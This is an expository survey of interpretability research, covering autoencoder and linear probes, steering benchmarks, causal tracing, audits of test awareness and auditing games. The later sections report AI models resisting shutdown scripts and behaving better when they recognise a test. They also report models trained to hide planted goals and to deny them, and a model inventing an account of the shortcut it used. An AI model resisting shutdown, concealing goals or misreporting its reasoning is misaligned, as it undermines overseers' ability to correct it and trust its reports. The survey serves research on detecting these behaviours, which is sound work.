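The researchers simulate a practitioner who knows five standard methods. For each dataset, she picks the method that does best on one set of held-out examples, and the researchers score her choice on another set. Then they add autoencoder probes to her options and see whether her scores rise. This prevents a researcher from trying many autoencoders, reporting whichever did best on the final test, and mistaking luck for an advantage.

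Giving a practitioner the option of using autoencoder probes didn't raise her scores. With plenty of clean data, she chose one for 14 of the 113 datasets, and her average score fell slightly. With few examples or unequal classes, the option gave no meaningful improvement. When the labels were wrong, she couldn't use held-out examples to choose a probe, but a direct comparison of one autoencoder probe with an ordinary one also found no advantage.

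In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such results depend heavily on what input the ordinary probes are given.

| What autoencoder probes can read | What ordinary probes can read | Datasets where the autoencoder wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Each feature's highest value in the text | Last token | 19.6% |
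| Last token or whole text | Last token or whole text | 8.7% |

Most of the autoencoders' apparent gain came from reading the whole text, and more than half of their wins disappeared once the ordinary probes could do this too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the researchers wanted autoencoders to win and kept finding promising results, which vanished when they looked hard for a strong baseline.

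The autoencoders did better at finding mistakes in the data. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, but it often did not match the labels in CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of the disputed sentences were in fact ungrammatical, and a vote among three language models contradicted 25 per cent of the labels in a sample of 1,000. An ordinary probe also exposed these errors, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, presumably because it had less freedom to learn the wrong labels.

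### Harmful requests in disguise

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported testing whether autoencoder probes work better on unfamiliar data. The probes were meant to detect when a user wanted something harmful. The researchers disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are wrappers such as role-play meant to make a chatbot comply. They also wrapped harmful-looking text in harmless requests, such as a request to count its words. The final test used other datasets, new jailbreaks and new harmless wrappers.

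They scored each probe by the probability that it would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training examples. About 20 features together fit them and also worked on new examples of the familiar kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data. Training the autoencoders further on chatbot conversations closed only about half of the gap.

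The team had predicted the opposite because it expected a probe built from a few features to use relevant concepts, such as violence or danger, and an ordinary probe to also pick up coincidences in the training data.

Part of the problem was that the autoencoders lost information. The researchers trained ordinary probes on activations that an autoencoder had reconstructed. These probes scored only 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations when tested on familiar examples, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

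Kantamneni and colleagues traced another failure to a particular feature. The feature, automatically labelled "mentions of living rooms", scored 0.99 at recognising the phrase "living room" in English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations of those sentences. They then used GPT-4o to translate the phrase into 15 languages, and found that the feature was most active for English and inactive for French. In this case a better explanation would have been useful, because someone could have foreseen the failure from a more accurate label, such as "the English phrase 'living room'".

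The DeepMind comparison also slightly favoured the ordinary probe, because the researchers had used the autoencoders to find flaws in the data before comparing the methods. One of the most informative autoencoder features responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The researchers removed this and other differences in formatting before the comparison. They doubt that they would have noticed the question marks using only linear probes, although Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults by checking which ordinary texts such a probe responded to most.

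### What losing a benchmark shows

These experiments are good evidence that the autoencoders of early 2025 added little to ordinary probes for classifying text, but much weaker evidence that the features were false.

Suppose people's judgements of harm draw on 40 concepts, and an autoencoder has correctly found all 40. A probe limited to 20 of them can still perform worse than a probe that uses the full activations. Marks objected to treating the DeepMind results as a conclusive test of autoencoders for this kind of reason.

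Nanda replied that harmful intent is something people care about, so it counts against autoencoders if they can't find it and a linear probe can. He wouldn't have minded if the probe had done only slightly better, but he thought a clear gap meant that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts, either because they were poor or because the model had no single concept of harmful intent.

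Another possibility, suggested by a commenter, is that the model may represent harm slightly differently from how the people who labelled the data understood it. A feature that matched the model's representation would then predict the labels less accurately but describe the model more accurately. The commenter proposed testing whether the features predict when the model will refuse a request, which seems a fairer test of an explanation.

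Tests on artificial data give better reason to doubt sparse autoencoder features than their results as classifiers do. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on data made from known features. Three recovered only 7–9 per cent of the true features, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Real activations may differ from the artificial data, but the result shows that an autoencoder can rebuild its input fairly well and still miss most of the features that generated it.

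The linear probe's better benchmark result shows that people could do this task without understanding the model. It is weak evidence about tasks for which nobody can collect suitable training examples, so it doesn't show that understanding is useless.

The DeepMind team drew on more than one experiment when it reduced its work on autoencoders. Other groups had reported poor results on steering and on removing dangerous knowledge from models. The clearest successes were on fairly narrow tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for patterns in text. Nanda argued that if autoencoders were a great advance, good uses for them should not be so hard to find. Poor results on several tasks support this argument much better than a poor result on one, though the conclusion is still a judgement about where to put effort.

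### Making a model talk about baseball

Steering tests control directly. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of getting two Gemma models to work a chosen concept into their answers, using 500 concepts for each layer they studied. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for following the user's instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score was

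3 ÷ (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or zero if any of the three was zero. A fluent answer that follows the instruction but only half includes the concept scores 3 ÷ (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5. An answer that talks about nothing but baseball when the user wanted a recipe scores zero.

The researchers also tested how well most of the methods detected a concept in a text. In the averages below, guessing scores 0.5 for detection, and the maximum steering score is 2.

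| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trains a small edit to the activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trains one direction for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature with its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
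| Autoencoder feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Methods that were good at detecting concepts were often bad at steering the network. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. Using labelled examples to choose autoencoder features greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. Counting words, which doesn't involve the network, detected concepts nearly as well as the best methods.

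The comparison put autoencoders at a disadvantage because the concepts came from automatically generated labels for their features. If a feature represents baseball but is labeled "American cities", steering with it will produce text about baseball and score badly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels partly explain the poor results, and suggest trying better ones.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they checked how reliably the tag went with frequent activity of the feature in a post. After filtering out features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches.

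On several of the sites, the relabelled features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. They did worse than prompting overall, but were nearly as good at including the intended topic. Removing the filter made only a modest difference. This is some of the best evidence that describing a model's internals more accurately can give better control, because the labels came mainly from what the features responded to, and steering tested whether the features also had the corresponding effect.

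However, some of the improvement came from choosing better features, since the selected features steered better than random ones even when both sets kept their old labels. The new topics were also simpler, which may be why prompting improved too, but LoRA was scored on the original AxBench concepts. The result refutes the impression that autoencoder features can hardly steer a model, but it doesn't show that they match LoRA in a fair comparison. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to a model and expect it to be more useful for research than in products.

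### Finding a fact and changing it

An engineer may have an accurate account of one part of a process and still not know where to intervene. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports an example in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. Researchers had been using a method called causal tracing to find where models store facts, and had relied partly on the results to choose which layers to edit.

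Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns a probability of 0.923 to "Seattle". Adding random noise to the representation of "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then copies activations from a few layers of the undisturbed run into the noisy one, and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

tracing effect = (p restored − p noisy) ÷ (p original − p noisy).

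If the probability returns to 0.5, the effect is (0.5 − 0.001) ÷ (0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.54. A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact.

Hase and colleagues used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in a model, then tried to replace each with a false one by editing the weights at different layers. If it helps to edit a fact where the model stores it, edits should work best at layers with large tracing effects. At layer 6, the usual choice for the editing method ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

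One reason may be that ROME rarely failed, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Its average success was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, and other goals such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The layer edited then accounted for 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when they made the editing task resemble the tracing experiment by adding the same noise.

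They conclude that tracing and editing are used to answer different questions. Tracing can show where information about Seattle passes through the model, and that result still holds if an edit elsewhere can override the information. A successful edit is also poor evidence of where the information is, since editing somewhere else might have worked just as well.

Tracing was also of some use for editing. It led researchers to the activations at the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when they apply it there. The experiment covered short factual sentences and fairly small models, so the result may not hold for other kinds of knowledge.

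### Hiding the signs of a test from Claude

In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers made their tests of the model informative again, although they knew little about how it recognised them as tests. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the model, couldn't rule out that the model's rate of deception was low partly because it was aware of being tested.

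According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features connected with artificial situations became active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. Hua adds in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that such features had become active more often over the later stages of training. The researchers steered against these features and against directions obtained by comparing prompts such as "The following is a fiction scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

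When its awareness of being tested was suppressed, the model mentioned being tested much less often and sometimes misbehaved more, with misbehaviour rising to about 8 per cent. Transformer notes that it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. The DeepMind team says the autoencoder features worked no better than simply comparing prompts.

The DeepMind team raised the possibility, though it doubts it, that the steering itself caused the misbehaviour. This could happen because subtracting one average from another keeps everything that differs between the two sets of prompts. Write the direction as

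v = t + m,

where t is the model's recognition of a test and m is anything else that differs. Perhaps fictional scenarios also make the model think harder about ethics. Steering against v would then weaken its attention to ethics as well, and might make it misbehave even if it would always have behaved well towards real users.

One could check this by steering the model on tasks where it already seems to believe the user is real. Removing t should change little on those tasks, so a large rise in misbehaviour would suggest that m is the cause.

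When someone steers a chatbot towards baseball, anyone can tell whether it worked by reading the answer. In the audit, the researchers wanted to know how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test, which they couldn't observe directly. To treat the 8 per cent as an answer, they need good reason to believe that the direction affected awareness of tests and little else, which is a claim about the model's internals.

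### Nurses, professors and gendered words

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method that depends on people understanding what they remove from a classifier. Marks and colleagues tried to use it to remove gender bias from a classifier that judged from a short biography whether someone was a nurse or a professor. In the training data, gender matched profession perfectly, so a classifier could get every answer right by detecting gender, but it would then fail on female professors and male nurses.

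SHIFT works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the biased biographies.
2. Find the autoencoder features that it relies on.
3. Have a person inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the profession.
4. Ablate the features that the person judges irrelevant, such as those for gender, and optionally train the classifier a little more.

The resulting classifier did better on biographies where gender and profession were not linked. This correction required no examples of male nurses or female professors. Without such examples, the usual ways of removing a bias were unavailable, so interpretability seemed unusually well suited to this practical problem.

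*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the task was too easy to show this. It reports that a simple probe, trained on the biased biographies with gendered words deleted and using a different language model, was right 92.7 per cent of the time on the unbiased biographies. It also reports 89 per cent for a probe trained on unbiased data, which should have been an upper limit. The 92.7 per cent comes from a single run, so the difference may be luck, but deletion clearly works well here.

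Deleting the words requires knowing about the bias in advance, and knowing that a short list of words reveals it. Both are easy with gender in biographies. A person inspecting features might discover a bias that nobody had suspected. Marks puts less weight on this than on cases where developers know about a bias but may have no data that separates it from what they want. A person could still pick out the unwanted features. One commenter doubted that such cases would arise much in practice, since developers willing to put so much effort into interpretability could put the same effort into creating the data.

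### Analysis that led to better models

The comparisons so far test whether a particular tool is useful at the moment someone applies it. Understanding can also be useful by giving people ideas for better designs, and *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that it often has been. Potts gives these examples among others:

- In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what an image classifier relied on, and used it to find a classifier that set a new record on ImageNet, a standard test.
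- The discovery of induction heads, the pairs of attention heads that continue A B C A B with C, led to better state space models, an alternative to the usual design of language models.
- Studies of how models represent the positions of words helped researchers find schemes that work with much longer texts.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* says that interpretability findings inspired representation fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoReFT. In AxBench, LoReFT came second only to prompting, well ahead of the autoencoders. The findings helped researchers decide what kind of change to make to a model's representations, while an optimiser computed the specific change. Someone using LoReFT can therefore benefit from the findings without understanding anything about the model she is steering.

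The same paper describes a project that used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example helps or harms a model. Researchers used these estimates to discard harmful demonstrations, which let them train robots to state-of-the-art performance with 33 per cent of the original data. This explanation was useful in practice, though it concerns the data more than the mechanism inside the network.

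Potts's list shows that analysis can lead to better models, but not how often it does so, or whether trial and error would have found the same improvements. The list also depends on a broad definition of interpretability, which includes informal study of how networks learn and behave, even when that study relies heavily on intuition and trying things out.

Potts is stricter about safety. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Potts says that people noticed this from the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and corrected them by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or any other finding about the model's internals. He considers this a missed opportunity for interpretability, and says he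 still can't point to a case where it has succeeded in safety.

The informal analysis of GPT-4o should also count as interpretability by the definition Potts uses for his other examples. Developers needed to know why the model had become sycophantic, or at least found it helpful to know. The case is better evidence that they could find the cause without examining the model's internals than that they didn't need an explanation. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial tests of its behaviour for now. He would also invest in studying its activations, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

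### Checking a deception probe

The DeepMind team's linear probes generalised extremely well to unfamiliar harmful requests without the team understanding how the probes classified them. This weakens the general claim that people need to understand a classifier before they can trust it in new conditions, though Gao may still be right that understanding helps developers foresee failures. Smith and colleagues now think companies could use such probes in many places as monitors that need little compute.

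The researchers could establish this because people can usually tell whether a request is harmful by reading it, even when the model can't. They wrote new disguises, labelled the results and counted the probe's mistakes. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* objects to probes for deception inside a model, which can't be judged from the output alone, but not to probes for jobs like catching jailbreaks.

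Developers can train a deception probe on a few examples, and such probes sometimes generalise surprisingly well, even to models that researchers deliberately trained to underperform. But a model that has learned to deceive on its own may represent what it is doing differently. To test a probe on such a model, developers need cases in which they already know the model is deceiving someone, and if they could reliably identify those cases from its behaviour, they would have less need for the probe.

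The need for understanding therefore shifts from building the probe to validating it, although according to the post, better behavioural tests might work instead of mechanistic understanding. For example, developers might find situations in which a model's lies later become obvious, and check whether the probe had detected them at the time. That would be good evidence about lies that eventually come to light, but the probe's accuracy might be very different on lies that never do. A company could still use the probe as one alarm among several, since a true alarm is valuable even if the probe misses other lies, but it would have much less reason to take the absence of an alarm as a sign that the model was honest.

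## Whether explanations help to predict what a network will do

A researcher can test an explanation by changing the network's input and checking whether someone who has read the explanation can predict what the network will do. This requires neither a practical task nor access to the network's internals. Advocates of utility and advocates of understanding both have reason to accept the test, because it gives an objective score and measures how well the explanation helps people answer what-if questions, as explanations should on Woodward's interventionist account.

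Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the test to explanations that language models give for their own answers. It measures what they call counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets a person infer what the model would do with other inputs. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it does, the explanation was good in this sense, although it is wrong about birds. If it says that penguins can't fly, the explanation misled the reader about the model.

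To score an explanation, the researchers had a language model write up to ten related questions. People judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one. Precision is the share of implied answers that match those of the model being explained. If an explanation implies answers to eight questions and the model gives six of them, its precision is 75 per cent. A second measure, generality, is higher when the questions with implied answers differ more from each other.

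Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80 per cent on yes-or-no questions. In one failure, GPT-4 said it would be hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but it also said that pork belly would not be hard to find there. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility did not correlate with its precision. Training models to give explanations that people like may therefore do little to make the explanations more accurate.

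### What the explanation adds

A precision of 80 per cent is less impressive if readers could have predicted most of the answers anyway. Some later tests, including *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), therefore ask for each prediction twice, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the difference into a score:

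gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises a reader's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, it removes a third of her errors, so the gain is 0.33.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two descriptions of heart patients that differ in one or two details. Other language models read the explanations. Every model's explanations improved the readers' predictions, with gains of between 11 and 37 per cent. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar test with human users as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

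But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation was that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, from roughly 30–36 per cent to 28–33 per cent. They take the drop as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. But explanations from a model with no special access to the one being explained still produced about nine-tenths of the gain.

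### Explaining odd behaviour in ordinary conversations

The heart patients are a tidy case, because a prediction depends on a short list of known facts. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, wanted to test explanations of strange things that models do in real conversations. They built a system called CHIVE, which has four steps:

1. Run the model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collect 30 responses to each.
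2. Have a second model read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an AI agent investigate each case with 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects new responses, and measures how much more or less often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

One prompt contained a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down, and adds `min`. With a `max` of 10 and a `min` of 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses.

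Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses when the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, but still made it 57 per cent of the time with `upper` and `lower`. Removing the surrounding code made no real difference, and adding a comment that explained what the parameters did helped only a little. The agent concluded that Gemma was relying on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

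This explains the mistake well, but it doesn't describe what happens inside Gemma. Karvonen and colleagues state that they use "explanation" to mean a claim about behaviour, not internal computation. A test that only changes inputs couldn't distinguish the two parity networks described earlier, because they give the same output for every input.

### Three tools and no improvement

If tools that read activations help explain a model, they should help someone predict the results of such experiments. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with claims that a given edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. For the true claims, the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and for the false ones by no more than 15. The false claims were still plausible, because the agent had chosen to try those edits.

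Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In separate runs, it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times per claim. Several of the researchers had helped to develop these kinds of tools. The table shows how well each predictor ranked true claims about Gemma above false ones. The scale is the same as for the harmful-request probes, and guessing scores 0.5.

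| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool beat reading the transcript, and two of them made Gemini much worse. The researchers got the same result for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and when they allowed more or fewer consultations. They also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings, without success.

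The tools did change some predictions. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch and chose the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Opus leaned towards this explanation when it had only the transcript. But the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had simply picked a famous streamer and that changing the default wouldn't matter. In other cases the tools corrected a wrong guess, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

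The researchers conclude that the tools reveal the parts of an explanation but not the causal link between them. The outputs nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but a reader could usually see both in the transcript. The outputs explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims about Gemma, or 0.6 per cent. Vaguer clues were common, but adding them to the transcript-only predictions improved the score by just 0.001.

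### From coding mistakes to safety audits

Anthropic uses tools like these in the safety audits it publishes with new models. Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why their result may not carry over to such audits. Most of CHIVE's cases are simple mistakes or odd choices, whereas an audit might examine a model that wrote code to fool a grader, and the model may represent that kind of behavior more distinctly. Auditors also often want to know what a model believed, rather than how it would have responded to a different prompt, and they can focus on the few outputs that are unusually specific.

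The test also excluded tools that intervene on a model, because using one would be close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. Perhaps the causal connection is in the activations and current tools miss it, or perhaps finding it requires studying the weights.

Claims about beliefs often imply a prediction. For example, an audit might report that a model believed it was legitimate to bypass its permissions. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it believed otherwise, and these tools offer little evidence about that. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as suggestive. They also point out that most audits don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone.

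People sometimes defend the tools as a source of ideas for researchers to test. For example, the natural-language autoencoder drew attention to Russian before Claude wrote any. Karvonen and colleagues gave older Claude models a short description of Claude's use of Russian and asked for five possible causes. Opus 4.1's first guess was the right kind of faulty training data in nine of ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 had it among its first three guesses in six of ten. The people who wrote the description already knew the answer, which may have affected which details they included. Still, the result suggests that the autoencoder's hint was less necessary than it seemed.

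### Models with planted secrets

The tools had done better in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a secret and see whether an auditor can discover it. One was the 2025 exercise with the model that added chocolate to recipes. Anyone who knew that model's hidden goal could expect other odd habits. But some auditors found the goal largely by searching the training documents, as the DeepMind team objected.

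Karvonen and colleagues suggest another reason such games may be too easy. Training a model narrowly on a secret tends to leave something out of place in its activations. For example, if a model is hiding a particular word, an auditor can look for active concepts that are unrelated to the prompt. They report that similar strategies work on the chocolate model. With natural behaviour, the cause is usually already in the prompt, and the difficulty is telling which part it is.

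Larger tests have also found that success depends on how researchers planted the secret. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses. When the agent could only chat with the model, one of its guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. Success rose to 58 per cent with the most effective extra tool, in which another model wrote many varied texts for the target to continue. This tool did not examine the target's internals.

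Tools that used a model's internals raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned the planted behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training not to confess it. They made little difference on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations. The 2025 exercise had also used documents, so its success may reflect that training method more than how easily auditors could find a goal that arose naturally.

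### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes tried to stop a shutdown script, produced an explanation that predicted well. Gemini had to request maths problems one at a time. At the third problem, it learned that its next request would shut it down. It made that request immediately in only 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. When the researchers told it at the start to allow a shutdown, the figure rose to 84 per cent.

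In the remaining runs, Gemini's written reasoning always mentioned finishing the maths or at least saving its progress. The researchers inferred that conflicting instructions caused the resistance. If they were right, telling Gemini that shutdown took priority should end the resistance, and it did in all 1,000 runs.

This was a risky prediction, because a model with a strong drive to survive might have kept resisting. The researchers made the test harder by telling Gemini that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. It still complied every time, and so did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. The clearer prompt had also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, which was a second change. But all three models also complied every time under the original instructions if the shutdown came after they had finished the maths, which supports the idea that the conflict between instructions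 mattered.

A commenter suggested instead that the models may recognise that staying on would help them reach their goals, but not strongly enough to disobey an explicit order. This explanation also predicts that a clear order will work, so the experiment can't rule it out. A reply argued that the models may have wanted to avoid shutdown only to complete the task they were given, and that nothing in the results required a more general drive. Google DeepMind says its results don't rule out a mild preference for survival.

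The explanation also doesn't predict, for every model, how clear an instruction has to be. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a similar experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, in which xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown 72 per cent of the time when instructed to allow it, 67 per cent when the instruction covered shutdowns that would interrupt the task, and 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. *ShutdownMod* (2026) found that some newer models still occasionally disobey explicit shutdown instructions during coding work.

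A model's written reasoning can also suggest a false explanation. In a case described by Karvonen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, citing the show's popularity in its reasoning. When they moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen chose it only 4 times. The DeepMind researchers would have had much less reason to believe their explanation if they had only read Gemini's reasoning.

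### Better predictions without an explanation

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments to train models to predict their own reactions. They trained two versions of Qwen, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, each on about 40,000 claims about its own behaviour. The model saw one of its own conversations and a proposed edit, and answered yes or no to whether the edit would have made a difference.

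They then tested the models on a kind of question that wasn't in the training. A user had added a hint, such as an opinion about who was in the wrong in a quarrel, and the model had to say whether it would have answered differently without the hint. Before training, the smaller Qwen always said yes. After training, it said yes in 82 per cent of cases where the user's opinion had mattered and 9 per cent of those where it hadn't. It distinguished the two less well on exam questions with planted answers, where the figures were 83 and 53 per cent. Both versions also improved on new CHIVE cases, including some from a different source of conversations, and nearly matched Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

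A trained model answers with a single word, so it predicts without giving a readable explanation. Its predictions also don't seem to come from self-knowledge, because a Llama model trained on the same claims about Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Both models may simply have learned what sort of edit tends to matter.

Training the models to write out explanations worked less well. The larger Qwen got better at reporting when a hint had influenced it, but the smaller one didn't. The researchers then gave the explanations to other models and asked them to predict the results of edits. The weakest of these models predicted better than they had with the transcript alone, but the strongest predicted worse, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

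This conflicts with the gains that Mayne and colleagues found. Karvonen and colleagues think the tasks may account for the difference, since a judgement based on a short table of facts is probably easier to explain than a strange mistake in a long conversation. The models that read the explanations may also matter, and Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that theirs were not the most capable available.

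### Training explanations to predict

In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Jacob Steinhardt of the research organisation Transluce proposes training an AI assistant to make predictions. Developers would choose a prediction task that the assistant can do well only if it has learned something important about a network's internals. They would train it on a lot of data and build it so that people can extract and read what it has learned. Steinhardt presents this as a way to combine the pragmatic and ambitious approaches.

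Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built an assistant of this kind for Llama-3.1-8B. It has two parts. An encoder turns an activation a into a short list of concepts:

a′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁a + b).

W₁ and b give each of 32,768 concepts a score, TopK keeps the 16 highest and sets the rest to zero, and W₂ turns the result into numbers that the decoder, a language model, takes as input. The decoder does not receive the original activation.

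The training data are passages from the web, each cut into three pieces. Llama reads the first two, the encoder compresses its activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third. The encoder improves only by passing on information that helps with this prediction. The researchers then train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes, such as a user's job. The encoder isn't given the questions, so its list has to be useful for many of them.

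In one test, the researchers asked Llama for a large prime number and gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever mathematical trick. The decoder was much more likely to reveal the hint. But the decoder did best when the researchers removed the 16-concept limit and let it read the activations directly, which also removed the part that people can inspect.

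The short list is meant to let people check the decoder's explanations, but it works better in some cases than in others. Llama often ranks 9.11 as larger than 9.9. The decoder's explanation was sometimes that Llama was thinking of dates, and concepts related to dates were active in over 90 per cent of these cases. Earlier research had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the mistake, which is independent causal evidence for this explanation.

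The evidence is weaker for Llama's refusals of harmful requests. The decoder attributed about half of them to worries about legal liability, although Llama usually mentioned the user's safety. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts. But the description also included full stops and references to future events, so the concept might have been active for reasons unrelated to the law. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to test directly why Llama refused.

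They nevertheless say that if an assistant succeeds at such tasks, "its competence implies understanding". This claim is too strong for tasks that only involve predicting behaviour. Opus predicted the results of CHIVE's edits fairly well without seeing any activations, and the Llama model learned to predict Qwen from examples alone. The claim is more plausible for another task they suggest, finding neurons whose removal switches off a given behaviour, because that would be hard to do reliably without some information about the network's parts. Even then, the assistant might explain no more than de Regt's oracle does.

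Whether people get an explanation therefore depends on what they can extract from the assistant. A list of active concepts doesn't meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria, because it leaves out the steps from cause to effect. Steinhardt suggests replacing the list with something more structured, such as logical formulas, and having assistants make claims that people can test. He would also reward an assistant for how well people perform after reading its answers, perhaps using a language model in place of the people.

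If people's task is to predict what the network will do, training an assistant to help them would amount to training for counterfactual simulatability. The reward would have to depend on the accuracy of their predictions rather than their approval, since Chen and colleagues found that plausible explanations were no more precise than others. The choice of reader would also matter, because an assistant that learned to help a weak language model might produce the kind of explanation that misled the strongest readers in the CHIVE experiments.
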